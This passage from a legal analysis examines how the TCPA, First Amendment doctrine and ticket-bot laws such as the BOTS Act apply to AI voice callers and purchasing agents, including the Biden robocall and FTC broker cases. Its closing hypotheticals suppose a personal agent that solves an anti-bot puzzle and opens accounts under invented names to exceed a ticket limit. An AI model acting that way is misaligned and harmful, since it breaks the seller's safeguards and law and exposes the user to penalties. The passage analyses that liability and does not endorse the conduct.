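The FCC's ruling "confirms" that the 1991 act already covered AI-generated voices, so it did not create a new prohibition. Some AI-voice calls remain legal. A pharmacy can use an AI voice for automated reminders to patients who have agreed to receive them, and a charity can use one to call home landlines within the FCC's limits. In practice, the ruling showed state attorneys general and private plaintiffs that the FCC would back them, and it showed companies selling AI callers that they could not defend their products by claiming they were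 equivalent to live agents.

### The fake Biden calls

The ruling came less than three weeks after the best-known AI robocall. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice. ASIS International's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI-Generated Voices*, citing the state Attorney General, reports that the message discouraged them from voting in the primary by telling them their votes would matter in November instead. The caller ID was also spoofed to show the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

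Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. The FCC proposed a $6 million fine in May 2024 and imposed it that September. Although the FCC's descriptions of the case mention the cloned voice alongside the spoofing, the fine rested on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, not the voice rule. The Act bans sending false caller ID information with intent to defraud or cause harm, so Kramer would have faced the same charge if a person had imitated the voice.

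Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, paid $1 million in an August 2024 settlement that also wasn't about the voice. The Congressional Research Service lists it under violations of call authentication rules, which require phone companies to attach a digital signature to calls showing how sure they are that the caller may use the number displayed. Lingo had given these calls the highest rating.

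New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer under its own laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

The spoofing charge was probably easier to prove because the FCC could apply the caller ID law to every call. Under the voice rule, it would have had to separate calls to mobiles from calls to landlines, since a political message to a home landline can fall within the exemption for non-commercial calls. The case is still the standard example of an illegal AI robocall, but we can learn little from it about how the voice trigger works.

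### The "AI-generated call" proposal

Under the voice rule, a caller must say who is responsible for the call but doesn't have to say that the voice is synthetic. This hardly mattered when recordings crackled, because people could tell they were hearing a machine. If the voice is good enough, the called person may never suspect a machine, and people rarely complain about a violation they didn't notice. Because the rule applies based on something the recipient can hear, it gets harder to enforce as the voices improve.

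The FCC's second *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), a notice of proposed rules issued in August, would have required callers to disclose at the start of a call that they were using AI and to warn people, when asking for consent, that they might receive AI calls. The Commission also asked whether a special tone or an on-screen icon would work better than a spoken notice.

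To specify who had these duties, it proposed defining an "AI-generated call" as an outbound call that uses any tool to generate an artificial or prerecorded voice, or a text, with "computational technology or other machine learning", including large language models, to communicate with the called person.

The definition was broader than the disclosure duty attached to it. It included texts, but under the notice a text would need a disclosure only if the sender had also used an autodialer, and few senders do after *Duguid*. The furniture chain's 10,000 AI-written texts would have been "AI-generated calls" that required no disclosure. "Computational technology" is also broad enough to include the synthetic voices that banks used long before language models. The FCC asked whether it needed a definition at all, since the statute already covered artificial voices.

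The most useful part of the notice concerned people with speech or hearing disabilities. Someone who can't speak and types into a speech-generating device is calling in an artificial voice, so by the logic of the February ruling they need consent even to call a friend's mobile. The FCC proposed to exempt such calls if they contained no advertising, and did not plan to ask callers to prove their disability. A friend has almost certainly consented anyway, but someone calling a stranger's mobile about a lost dog may not have that defense, and Congress can't have had such callers in mind.

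Public comments closed in October 2024, and the proposal appears to have stalled. The Congressional Research Service's May 2026 survey of FCC robocall action includes the February ruling but no rule defining AI-generated calls or requiring their disclosure. It lists as pending the QUIET Act, which would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to emulate a human being. The FCC's October 2026 changes to its robocall rules concerned opt-outs and bank fraud alerts, according to Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026).

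### Courts can now read the words for themselves

When the FCC issued the February ruling, most trial judges would have had to follow it. Under the Hobbs Act, challenges to certain agency orders go to the appeals courts. Seven federal appeals courts had concluded that trial courts must therefore accept the FCC's readings of the TCPA, as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) explains.

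In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, a chiropractic practice sued over unsolicited fax advertisements. While the case was pending, the FCC decided that the TCPA didn't cover faxes received through an online service, and the trial court treated that decision as binding. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the trial court was not bound by it. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* (2025), trial courts must interpret the law independently, "while affording appropriate respect to the agency's interpretation".

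A company sued over its AI caller can therefore argue that the FCC misread the statute. Its best argument is probably about home landlines. The clause that protects them bans using an artificial or prerecorded voice "to deliver a message", and the company could say that holding a two-way conversation isn't delivering a message. This argument is much weaker for mobile phones, because the clause on them doesn't contain those words. The company could also say that in 1991 Congress was thinking of machines that talked but couldn't listen.

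The plaintiff has the plainer reading. A computer-made voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, and the text makes no exception for artificial voices that converse well. The Ninth Circuit remarked in *Trim* that an artificial voice could include "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". The remark isn't binding, because it was an aside in a case about texts, but the FCC cited it and other judges may too. *Duguid* also supports the plaintiff. Judges who refused to stretch "autodialer" to cover newer machines should not narrow "artificial voice" just because newer machines sound better.

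So I expect most courts to agree with the FCC, at least on calls to mobile phones. The outcome is less certain for soundboard and live-translation calls, because a person takes part in them and judges no longer have to accept the Commission's view that this makes no difference.

### An agent phones a restaurant

Suppose Dana asks her personal agent to book a table for four on Saturday. The agent calls a restaurant and asks in a synthetic voice whether eight o'clock is free. It makes only one call, to a business that wants bookings, and it isn't selling anything. But the TCPA has no minimum number of calls, and its mobile clause has no exception for calls without a sales pitch, so whether the call is legal depends mostly on whether it reaches a mobile phone.

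If the restaurant's phone is an ordinary business landline, the voice ban doesn't apply, because the line is neither residential nor on the list of specially protected numbers. The restaurant might still have a claim if it pays for each incoming call, as the owner of a toll-free number does. The FCC's identification rule is written to cover "all" artificial voice messages, so the agent should probably open by saying that it is calling on Dana's behalf.

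Many small restaurants use the owner's mobile instead. The agent then needs consent, even if the owner uses the phone for business. Dana can argue that the owner published the number so that customers would call it. The FCC has long treated people who knowingly give out a number as agreeing to calls there, unless they say otherwise, and a booking is the kind of call the owner was inviting. A court would probably accept this defense. It is weaker if the restaurant's page says "no automated calls", or if the agent found the number somewhere other than the restaurant's own listing.

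The agent may not know which case it is in, because Americans can move a landline number to a mobile and the digits don't reveal the type of phone. An operator could check each number against a lookup service before dialing. A call center would do this routinely, but a personal assistant might not. The agent could also avoid the voice trigger by dialing, pressing the menu keys, waiting silently on hold, and connecting Dana to do the talking when somebody picks up.

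A restaurant can also use an AI agent to answer its phone and take bookings. The voice ban doesn't cover these calls because the restaurant didn't place them, so a customer who hears a synthetic voice has no claim under the TCPA, although other laws may apply. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), a customer who had phoned a Domino's to place an order sued the company whose AI took the call, and a California federal court let her claims under the state's wiretapping law proceed. If the restaurant's booking agent later calls a customer's mobile to say that the table is ready, the restaurant needs that customer's consent, because the agent has placed a call in an artificial voice.

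## Free-speech limits on robocall rules

A law that requires a restaurant's AI booking agent to get a customer's consent before phoning her restricts the restaurant's speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits such laws. It forbids Congress to abridge "the freedom of speech", and the same limit binds the states and agencies such as the FCC.

How closely a judge examines a law depends on what it regulates. A law on conduct, such as a cap on how many restaurant tables one person may hold, needs little more than a sensible reason. A law that restricts speech regardless of its message, such as a ban on all loudspeaker trucks after nine at night, is "content-neutral". It faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a significant interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A ban on only political loudspeaker trucks would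 be "content-based" because it singles out a subject. It would face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and the least restrictive means, and the government usually loses. Courts protect advertising less than political speech.

Robocall laws are hard to place in this scheme because dialing looks like conduct, but people usually call to say something. In the Supreme Court's *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that no one doubted the TCPA regulates speech. Governments have therefore defended these laws mainly by arguing that they apply regardless of the message.

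### Early rulings and two state laws

That defense worked at first. In *Moser v. FCC* (1995), telemarketers challenged the TCPA's clause on recorded calls to homes. A trial judge in Oregon had struck it down for treating commercial calls more harshly than others, but the Ninth Circuit reversed because the statute itself restricted every recorded call. The commercial distinction came from the FCC's exemptions, which the telemarketers had not challenged. Callers could still use live staff or have a live person introduce the recording. The same year, the Eighth Circuit upheld a Minnesota law on automated calls after a candidate for governor challenged it.

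In 2015 the Supreme Court tightened the test for whether a law is content-based in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, a case about signs. Under *Reed*, a law that distinguishes between messages on its face is content-based even if the legislature had an innocent motive.

South Carolina's robocall law failed that test within weeks. It covered recorded calls that were consumer sales pitches or "of a political nature", so it banned a recorded invitation to a political rally but allowed one to a church supper. The authorities had arrested Robert Cahaly, a Republican political consultant, in 2010 over automated calls to voters, and he sued after prosecutors dropped the charges. In *Cahaly v. LaRosa* (2015), the Fourth Circuit assumed that protecting privacy at home was a compelling interest but still struck the law down. The state could have limited the hours of calls, made callers identify themselves,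 or relied on do-not-call lists. The law also put no limits on other recorded calls, which fits poorly with the aim of protecting privacy at home.

Indiana's law banned recorded calls on any subject unless the person called had agreed to them. Its exceptions covered schools calling parents, employers calling staff about work schedules, and callers with a current business or personal relationship. Patriotic Veterans, a group that wanted to send Indiana voters recorded political messages, argued that these exceptions favored some subjects over others. In *Patriotic Veterans v. Zoeller* (2017), the Seventh Circuit rejected that argument because the exceptions depended on who was calling whom, not on what the call was about. For example, the law let people send recorded political messages to their friends without getting consent first.

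Indiana's law therefore restricted more speech than South Carolina's, and it survived for that reason. A legislature that has to restrict all callers equally can't easily use a robocall law against its critics, though the result looks perverse to callers. Montana's law, like South Carolina's, singled out calls on listed subjects, including political campaigns, and the Ninth Circuit struck it down in 2019.

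### *Barr*: removing the exception and keeping the ban

Congress made a similar mistake in 2015, when it amended the TCPA to allow robocalls to mobiles made solely to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) and three other groups wanted to robocall mobiles too, for campaigning, fundraising and polling. They argued that the exception made the whole ban content-based and therefore unconstitutional.

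Six justices agreed that the exception violated the First Amendment. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in the lead opinion that the law allowed robocalls asking people to pay a government debt but not robocalls asking for campaign donations, a distinction he called "about as content-based as it gets". The government argued that the law depended on the caller's economic activity, but Kavanaugh wrote that it depended on whether the caller was speaking about a particular topic. The government conceded that the exception could not survive strict scrutiny.

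But seven justices also voted to strike out only the debt-collection exception. Since 1934, the Communications Act, which contains the TCPA, has had a clause that keeps the rest of the Act in force if one provision is struck down. The consultants therefore won their equal-treatment argument but still could not robocall mobiles, and the debt collectors lost their right to do so. Gorsuch, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas on the remedy, would have barred the government from enforcing the ban against the plaintiffs. Kavanaugh thought this would in effect let everybody robocall mobiles.

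The consultants also argued that Congress's willingness to let debt collectors interrupt people cast doubt on how much it cared about their privacy. Kavanaugh granted that this had some force, but he saw the law as a very broad ban with a small exception, not one "littered with exceptions". Gorsuch answered that the exception covered millions of loans, and that the public complains to the FTC about debt collection more than about any other industry. He also pointed out that most mobile customers no longer pay for each call, though per-call charges were one reason for the 1991 ban.

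Kavanaugh wrote that a general robocall ban "would be permissible under the First Amendment", though only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three justices, would have applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld even the debt exception. The ban therefore looks safe for now, but mostly because it has few exceptions. Companies facing robocall suits also argued that the ban was void from 2015 until the Court removed the debt exception in 2020. A Louisiana trial court accepted this argument, and the Sixth Circuit rejected it in 2021.

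The plaintiffs in *Barr* did not challenge the FCC's own exemptions for certain calls to mobiles, including package-delivery notices and some healthcare calls. These exemptions are vulnerable because they also depend on what the call is about. The law firm Manatt's *Correct TCPA Exemptions, Industry Group Asks FCC* describes a trade group that cited *Barr* against the FCC's different numerical limits for healthcare messages and other exempt calls. The group's argument is strong, but winning in court could hurt its members, since the remedy in *Barr* was to remove the favored treatment. A pharmacy could lose its right to make automated refill calls without consent.

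### The Club for Growth petition

On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth used the same inequality to argue for another exemption. According to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), the group wants any political caller to be allowed to make noncommercial political calls to mobiles in an artificial or prerecorded voice, including an AI-generated one, without prior consent.

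The conditions would match those for noncommercial recorded calls to home landlines. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists them as at most three calls from the same caller to a line in 30 days, an automated way to opt out, and a do-not-call list for each caller. The calls would also have to be free to the recipient.

The Club says the current rules chill political speech and that AI callers would help groups reach voters in more languages. Its president, David McIntosh, told the Associated Press that talking to a voter deserves at least as much constitutional protection as telling someone a parcel is on its way, in a story ABC News ran as *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The group also denies that the AI calls would be robocalls, which is hard to reconcile with a statute that explicitly mentions artificial voices.

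Opponents mostly object to the volume of calls and the risk of deception. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, calls the three-call limit meaningless because so many campaigns, committees and non-profits could each use it. If forty groups targeted one swing district, a voter there could lawfully get 120 calls in a month. Callers would also have ten days to act on a request to stop, which is a long time just before an election. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that an unwanted call interrupts people just as much when it is political. FCC Commissioner Anna Gomez predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation".

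A consent rule also lets the government act against a deceptive call without judging whether the message was true. In 2020 Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent robocalls falsely warning voters in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million for calling without consent. Under the waiver, some laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply, ABC News reports, but the government would have to prove more to use them.

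The Club is right that the FCC treats delivery notices better than campaign messages. But its constitutional argument is weaker, because *Barr* suggests that a court would fix the inequality by ending the exemption for delivery notices. The FCC can instead add exemptions, so the Club had good reason to go there. Yet an exemption for "political" calls would draw another line by subject. A food bank that wanted to robocall mobile phones for donations could then complain of unequal treatment, and officials would have to decide which calls count as political. EPIC objected that there was no workable definition.

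Replies to the petition were due on 19 October, 15 days before the midterm elections. The petition was still pending in late October, and the FCC does not appear to have ruled on it by early December.

### Is AI output speech?

When the Club for Growth writes a script and a synthetic voice reads it, the Club is speaking. A conversational agent is a harder case because no person chose the words the voter hears.

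Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo's *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) treats bots largely as a way for people to speak. It warns that a broad requirement that bots identify themselves could burden political and artistic speech, and that enforcing it could pressure anonymous people wrongly accused of being bots to reveal who they are. Lamo and Calo preferred narrower rules for particular harms. Most of the bots they had in mind posted what a programmer had written or arranged, so their argument fits a scripted campaign call better than an AI agent that writes its own replies.

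Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that AI output deserves protection, partly because companies shape what their models say and partly because listeners have a right to receive information. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody is communicating when a model produces a sentence, since neither the developer nor the user knew what it would be. Salib's argument seems weaker for agents acting on instructions. If a user tells an agent to ask a restaurant for a window table, the user wants the restaurant to get that message, whatever words the agent picks.

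Courts have only begun to consider whether AI output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. A federal trial judge in Florida let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She did not rule that AI output has no protection, though people often cite the case that way. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the point.

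In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in California struck down a state law on deceptive AI-made election material in August 2025. The lead plaintiff had made a parody advertisement using a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. The two decisions are compatible because in *Kohls* a person had plainly chosen what to say.

### Testing the claim on a purchase

If courts protect what an agent says more than what it does, lawmakers might conclude they should regulate only its actions. Suppose Dana asks her agent to find a used piano for under $800. It messages thirty sellers online, asks whether the pianos hold their tuning, offers one seller $600, and pays.

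A law requiring Dana's approval for purchases above $500 would almost certainly survive a free-speech challenge. The agent commits her by typing "I'll take it", but the law restricts the purchase and affects the words only incidentally. Kavanaugh wrote that *Barr* was not meant to disturb ordinary economic regulation of this kind. Breyer doubted that courts could separate such regulation from regulation of speech, because "[m]uch of human life involves activity that takes place through speech." The distinction can be fine even for prices. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a New York law on credit-card surcharges regulated speech, since shops could charge what they liked and the law controlled how they described their prices.

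A cap on how many sellers the agent may message in a day is a harder case. Sending messages is both an action and a way of speaking, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as it would to a robocall ban. The government would need evidence of harm, and the TCPA's privacy rationale doesn't fit sellers who advertised a piano and asked for messages well. An exemption for people who have already dealt with Dana would resemble Indiana's, while one for messages about charity sales would be open to the objection in *Barr*. The Supreme Court has since given legislatures a little more room, holding in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) that a rule isn't content-based merely because an official must read a sign to apply it.

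A rule requiring each message to open with "I am an AI agent" compels speech, even though the sentence is short. The free-speech group FIRE (2024) made that objection when the FCC proposed AI labels for political advertisements, and the AAPC (2024) opposed the FCC's proposed disclosure rule for AI calls as overly broad and costly for campaigns. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what average percentage of their gross receipts went to charity, but it indicated that a state could make them disclose that they were professionals. Requiring an AI agent to tell a seller that a machine is writing resembles requiring fundraisers to disclose their professional status, and such a rule is easier to defend in a sale than in a campaign.

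A seller with ten identical pianos might also limit each customer to one. A law against an AI agent using ten accounts to evade that limit would raise almost no free-speech concern, because it would restrict how many pianos the agent can buy, not what it can say about them.

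## Ticket laws: regulating the evasion of purchase limits

The U.S. Congress's *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (2016), the BOTS Act, forbids "any person" to "circumvent" a technological control, such as a security measure or a system that controls access, on a website or online service. The ban applies if the ticket issuer uses the control "to enforce posted event ticket purchasing limits" or to maintain the integrity of its posted "ticket purchasing order rules". It depends on whether a buyer circumvents someone else's safeguard, whereas the TCPA's triggers depend on the machine or voice the caller uses.

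### What the ban requires

"Any person" includes a company, a broker's employee and a fan, but not an AI agent, because the law doesn't treat an agent as a person. A case involving one would therefore have to be against someone who built, ran or used it.

The Act doesn't define "circumvent". In ordinary English the word means getting around something, which covers a program that skips a waiting page and probably also a person who enters a false name to buy a second batch. It is less clear whether a buyer circumvents a safeguard by passing through it, for instance by solving a puzzle meant to stop them.

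The buyer must get around a technological control. A drop-down menu that stops at four tickets probably counts as one, but a four-ticket limit stated only in the terms of sale doesn't. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed against a Georgia broker, describes such a menu on Ticketmaster's site. Sellers also check whether purchases come from verifiable accounts with their own payment cards, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Ticketmaster sometimes texts the buyer a code.

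The seller must have posted the limit or rule, so evading a secret cap doesn't break the Act. "Order rules" probably means rules about who may buy when, although "order" could also mean a purchase. For a 2025 Metallica concert at Virginia Tech, fan-club members could buy four tickets each in the first days, then students could buy two, and then the general public could buy six. Someone who faked a student account to buy early would be evading an order rule even if he bought only one ticket.

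The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. If a 150-seat jazz club set the same limits and used the same menus, a reseller who got around them would not violate the Act.

A separate clause bans selling, or offering to sell, a ticket obtained by circumvention. It applies to sellers who took part in the circumvention or could have controlled it, and to sellers who knew or should have known how the ticket was acquired. A broker therefore can't escape the Act by paying someone else to evade the limits.

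The Act exempts people who create or use software to investigate violations, or to do security research needed to find flaws in ticket sellers' controls. A university team could test whether an AI agent can get past a seller's checks if the team's purpose was to advance knowledge or help develop security products.

The FTC and state attorneys general can both enforce the Act, and the attorneys general do so by suing on behalf of their residents. Fans have no express right to sue, unlike people who receive illegal robocalls. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review. To collect a penalty, the FTC must show "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances".

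### A law about bots that doesn't mention them

The word "bots" occurs only in the Act's short title, and the ban itself doesn't mention software. The version the House passed in September 2016, the *Better On-line Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (2016), would have banned selling certain software and using it to buy tickets beyond a seller's posted limits. It covered software that was designed primarily to get around purchase limits, was marketed for that purpose, or had little other commercial use.

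A general-purpose AI agent fits none of these descriptions, because its maker also sells it for tasks like booking dentist appointments and returning shoes. Under the House bill, a broker could have told such an agent to open 500 accounts without violating the software ban. Congress instead enacted the Senate's text, which would make the same broker liable.

The change also made the law less clear. The House bill defined circumvention as avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing a measure "without the authority of" the system's operator. The enacted law drops the definition, leaving open whether a buyer can circumvent a control with the seller's permission. That question is now at issue in two lawsuits.

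### *FTC v. Key Investment Group*

Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, sued the FTC in July 2025, arguing in its *Complaint* (2025) that Congress had designed the Act to stop people from using computer scripts. The FTC sued the broker and its executives in August.

The FTC alleges that the company used more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts, some under invented names and others bought from strangers. It allegedly paid with thousands of card numbers, disguised its IP addresses, and received verification codes through SIM boxes, devices that hold many phone SIM cards. For one Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit, it allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets. That is fewer than six per account, so checking each account separately would not have revealed the violation.

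In its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Key Investment Group argued mainly that it could not have violated the Act because "KIG does not use bots." It also argued that Ticketmaster had known of and approved its methods since at least 2018, and that the Act was too vague to apply to people who don't use bots.

Chief Judge George Russell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected these arguments in April 2026 (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2026). He wrote that the statute applies to "any person" and that a law's title can't narrow its plain words. He added that "individuals who work in concert to recreate what bots otherwise accomplish" could cause the same harm Congress feared from bots. He also found that the Act applies regardless of how vigorously a seller enforces its policies, and left for later the factual question of whether Ticketmaster had condoned the purchases.

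Two senators, Marsha Blackburn and Ben Ray Luján, filed a brief saying that they had never understood the law to cover only bots. The judge found the brief helpful, but their recollections nine years later are weak evidence of what the rest of Congress meant in 2016, and the text of the law is a better guide.

The opinion doesn't discuss one textual point in the broker's favor. The exception for investigators and researchers permits them to "create or use any computer software or system", which is odd if the ban isn't about software. The drafters most likely carried the exception over from the House bill, where almost identical wording made sense. The point is probably not enough to overcome the words "any person".

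The ruling was on a motion to dismiss, so the judge assumed the FTC's allegations were true and decided only whether they would amount to a violation. The FTC still has to prove them, and the company can still argue that using several accounts isn't circumvention or that Ticketmaster allowed it. There appears to have been no later ruling by early December 2026.

### Software and hired hands

The first BOTS Act cases, in January 2021, did involve bots. The FTC (2021) accused three New York brokers of using hundreds of fictitious accounts and software that automatically found and reserved tickets. The brokers had bought more than 150,000 tickets. The settlements imposed over $31 million in penalties, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford more.

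Enforcement picked up after President Trump issued an executive order on ticket prices in March 2025, and the newer cases involve far more human labor. Elite Events, the Georgia broker, recruited people it called "pullers" to open accounts and buy tickets. In November 2024 one of its owners emailed more than fifty workers about a Tate McRae concert, telling them to "buy all we can" and to use a new account, card and email address if they had already bought tickets. The FTC counted 86,869 tickets for 2,431 events at which the firm went over the limit.

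Elite Events settled with the FTC in July 2026 for a penalty of more than $10.7 million, with all but $300,000 suspended because the defendants couldn't pay. By the FTC's figures, the firm had made over $3.5 million from reselling the tickets, so the amount due was less than a tenth of the profit. Some of the accounts were in workers' real names, and no court has decided whether it counts as circumvention when several people each buy within the limit for the same employer.

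The largest case so far began on 15 October 2026, when the Justice Department sued REPS & Company, a San Diego ticket broker, and three of its executives. *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes* (Alston, 2026) reports that the company allegedly spent more than $1.3 billion on the 18.5 million tickets. It allegedly used about 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets to a Beyoncé concert in Kansas City. The government says REPS used overseas workers, virtual cards and an internal "Error Bible" to get past Ticketmaster's limits, according to *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026). REPS had not responded publicly when WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026) appeared two days after the suit.

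A law that applied only to software might have missed much of this. It would also have led to arguments about whether a worker who clicks through eight browser windows is a bot, much like the arguments over click-to-dial systems under the TCPA.

### Can a ticket seller break the law by tolerating evasion?

In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. The suit claims that Ticketmaster let brokers exceed its purchase limits and then took fees when they resold the tickets on its own resale marketplace. Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, puts the alleged resale fees at $3.7 billion from 2019 to 2024. According to Sanchez (2026), in *Ticketmaster Faces Legal Challenge from FTC and Florida Over Ticket Pricing*, the FTC cites an internal review that found five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and had bought 246,407 tickets through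 them.

The BOTS Act claim rests on the resale clause. Under the FTC's theory, Ticketmaster breaks the law if it offers a ticket for sale when it knew or should have known that a broker had evaded the purchase limit to get it, even though the limit was Ticketmaster's own.

Live Nation replies that Congress wrote the Act to help ticket sellers. In a motion quoted in TheWrap's *Live Nation and Ticketmaster Request Dismissal in FTC Lawsuit*, the company said the government wanted to hold it liable "merely for knowing that some brokers used multiple accounts". When the FTC cited the Key Investment Group ruling, Live Nation answered that the Maryland case was about circumvention and its own was about resale. Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company's bid* reports that the company also pointed to the Maryland judge's description of Ticketmaster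 as the party whose safeguards the brokers had bypassed.

Live Nation also argues that making it illegal to tolerate evasion would give sellers a reason to drop their purchase limits or close their resale sites. The Act protects only limits that a seller posts and enforces, so a seller with no limits can't be liable for their evasion. *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act* (Houghton, 2026) reports the company's claims that it has spent more than $1 billion fighting scalpers since 2010 and blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025.

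The incentive is real, but artists set many of the limits and would object if Ticketmaster abandoned them. Live Nation's textual argument seems stronger. A broker who lists a ticket is the one selling it, in the usual sense, while the marketplace introduces the buyer and takes a cut. The FTC can answer that the clause also covers anyone who offers a ticket for sale, and that Congress made no exception for ticket issuers.

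The judge in Los Angeles refused to dismiss the case on 28 September 2026 (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). As in Maryland, the ruling decided only that the claims could go forward. On 19 November the government asked the judge to strike ten of the company's twelve remaining defenses. The FTC wants the trial to start in April 2028, and Live Nation wants October.

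The government's positions in the two cases are slightly awkward to reconcile. In Maryland it needs to show that Ticketmaster's controls were real safeguards that a broker circumvented, while in Los Angeles it says that Ticketmaster deliberately ignored such evasion. Both can be true, because a broker can circumvent a control that Ticketmaster fails to enforce. But if Ticketmaster helped brokers get past its controls, it is harder to call what they did circumvention, and the Act no longer contains the House bill's wording on authority, which could have settled the question.

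### Laws that do depend on software

New York bans the use of "ticket purchasing software", which its Arts and Cultural Affairs Law defines as a machine or program that, alone or with human help, gets past a ticket platform's security measures. Violations can bring criminal penalties. Because the definition depends on what the software does, it includes a general-purpose agent that gets past a control. The House bill would not have covered such an agent. Elite Events' pullers are harder to fit within New York's definition, except where a program such as an IP-disguising service did some of the evading.

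The UK's Breaching of Limits on Ticket Sales Regulations 2018 create a criminal offense with three main parts. A person must use software designed to help complete any part of an online ticket purchase, intend to get more tickets than the seller's limit allows, and do so with a view to someone's financial gain. The software part is so easy to meet that liability depends mostly on whether the person intended to exceed the limit.

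In 2019 the EU amended its directive on unfair commercial practices to ban traders outright from reselling event tickets to consumers if they acquired the tickets by using "automated means" to get round a limit on the number a person can buy or any other purchase rule. The ban, which member states had to apply from May 2022, doesn't cover the automated purchase itself.

| Law | Does it require software? | What must the buyer evade? | Does it require resale or profit? |
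|---|---|---|---|
| US BOTS Act | No | A control that enforces a posted limit or order rule | No |
| New York | Yes | A platform's security measure or limit control | No |
| UK 2018 regulations | Yes | Nothing, but the buyer must intend to exceed a limit | Yes, an aim of financial gain |
| EU directive | Yes, "automated means" | A limit on numbers or another purchase rule | Yes, resale by a trader to consumers |

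Other places regulate the resale price, regardless of how the reseller got the ticket. Shearer (2026), in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, reports that Vermont capped resale prices at 10% above face value in 2026, that the District of Columbia's council passed the same cap in July, and that Ireland, France, Japan and other countries ban resale above face value. A price cap leaves little reason to buy in bulk for resale, whether the buyer is a bot, an agent or a student in a call center. But it doesn't deter bulk buyers who don't plan to resell.

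### Dana's agent buys tickets

Suppose Dana wants to see a band at a 3,000-seat theater. The seller has posted a limit of four tickets per customer.

If the agent logs in to Dana's own account, waits in the queue and buys two tickets with her card, it hasn't bypassed any control, so the BOTS Act doesn't apply. The EU ban doesn't apply either, since nobody is reselling the tickets. A term forbidding automated purchases is not by itself a technological control, though if the seller has one, Dana may have broken her contract, and computer-access law may raise separate questions.

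Before checkout, the site asks the buyer to pick out the pictures that contain traffic lights, a puzzle meant to exclude machines. Her agent solves it and buys only two tickets, which is within the limit. This still creates a real risk under the BOTS Act, which covers circumventing a control that the seller uses to enforce a limit, even if the buyer never exceeds it. Sellers often use such puzzles against bulk buyers, and a machine that solves one defeats the puzzle's purpose.

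Dana's lawyer could respond that the agent didn't circumvent the control, because it solved the puzzle correctly. The lawyer could also argue that the puzzle doesn't count tickets and that the seller may have installed it only to keep its site from crashing. A court would probably want evidence of why the seller used it. The FTC is unlikely to pursue Dana, because all its cases have concerned brokers who far exceeded the limits. A company whose agent solves these puzzles for a million customers has more reason to worry. It could reduce its risk by having the agent ask each customer to solve the puzzle.

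The EU ban might apply if a professional reseller did this. The agent is an automated means, and a rule against machines could count as one of the "other" rules on buying tickets, so buying just two tickets could be enough for the ban to apply. Dana is going to the concert, so the ban doesn't affect her.

**Extra accounts.** Dana asks her agent to buy twelve tickets for a family reunion. The agent finds that the limit is four, opens two more accounts under invented names, and buys four tickets with each of the three accounts. The FTC says Key Investment Group did the same thing on a much larger scale. The reunion is no defense, because the circumvention clause applies whatever the tickets are for. If each false account counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be over $100,000. Even if Dana never told the agent to invent anyone, a court could infer knowledge from objective circumstances,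 such as her asking for three times the posted limit. Whether Dana, the agent's operator or its developer should be responsible for the false names is a general question of liability.

The result changes if the agent uses her brother's and sister's real accounts, with their permission, and each of them attends with their own family. No customer then has more than four tickets, so the agent does not seem to have evaded anything.

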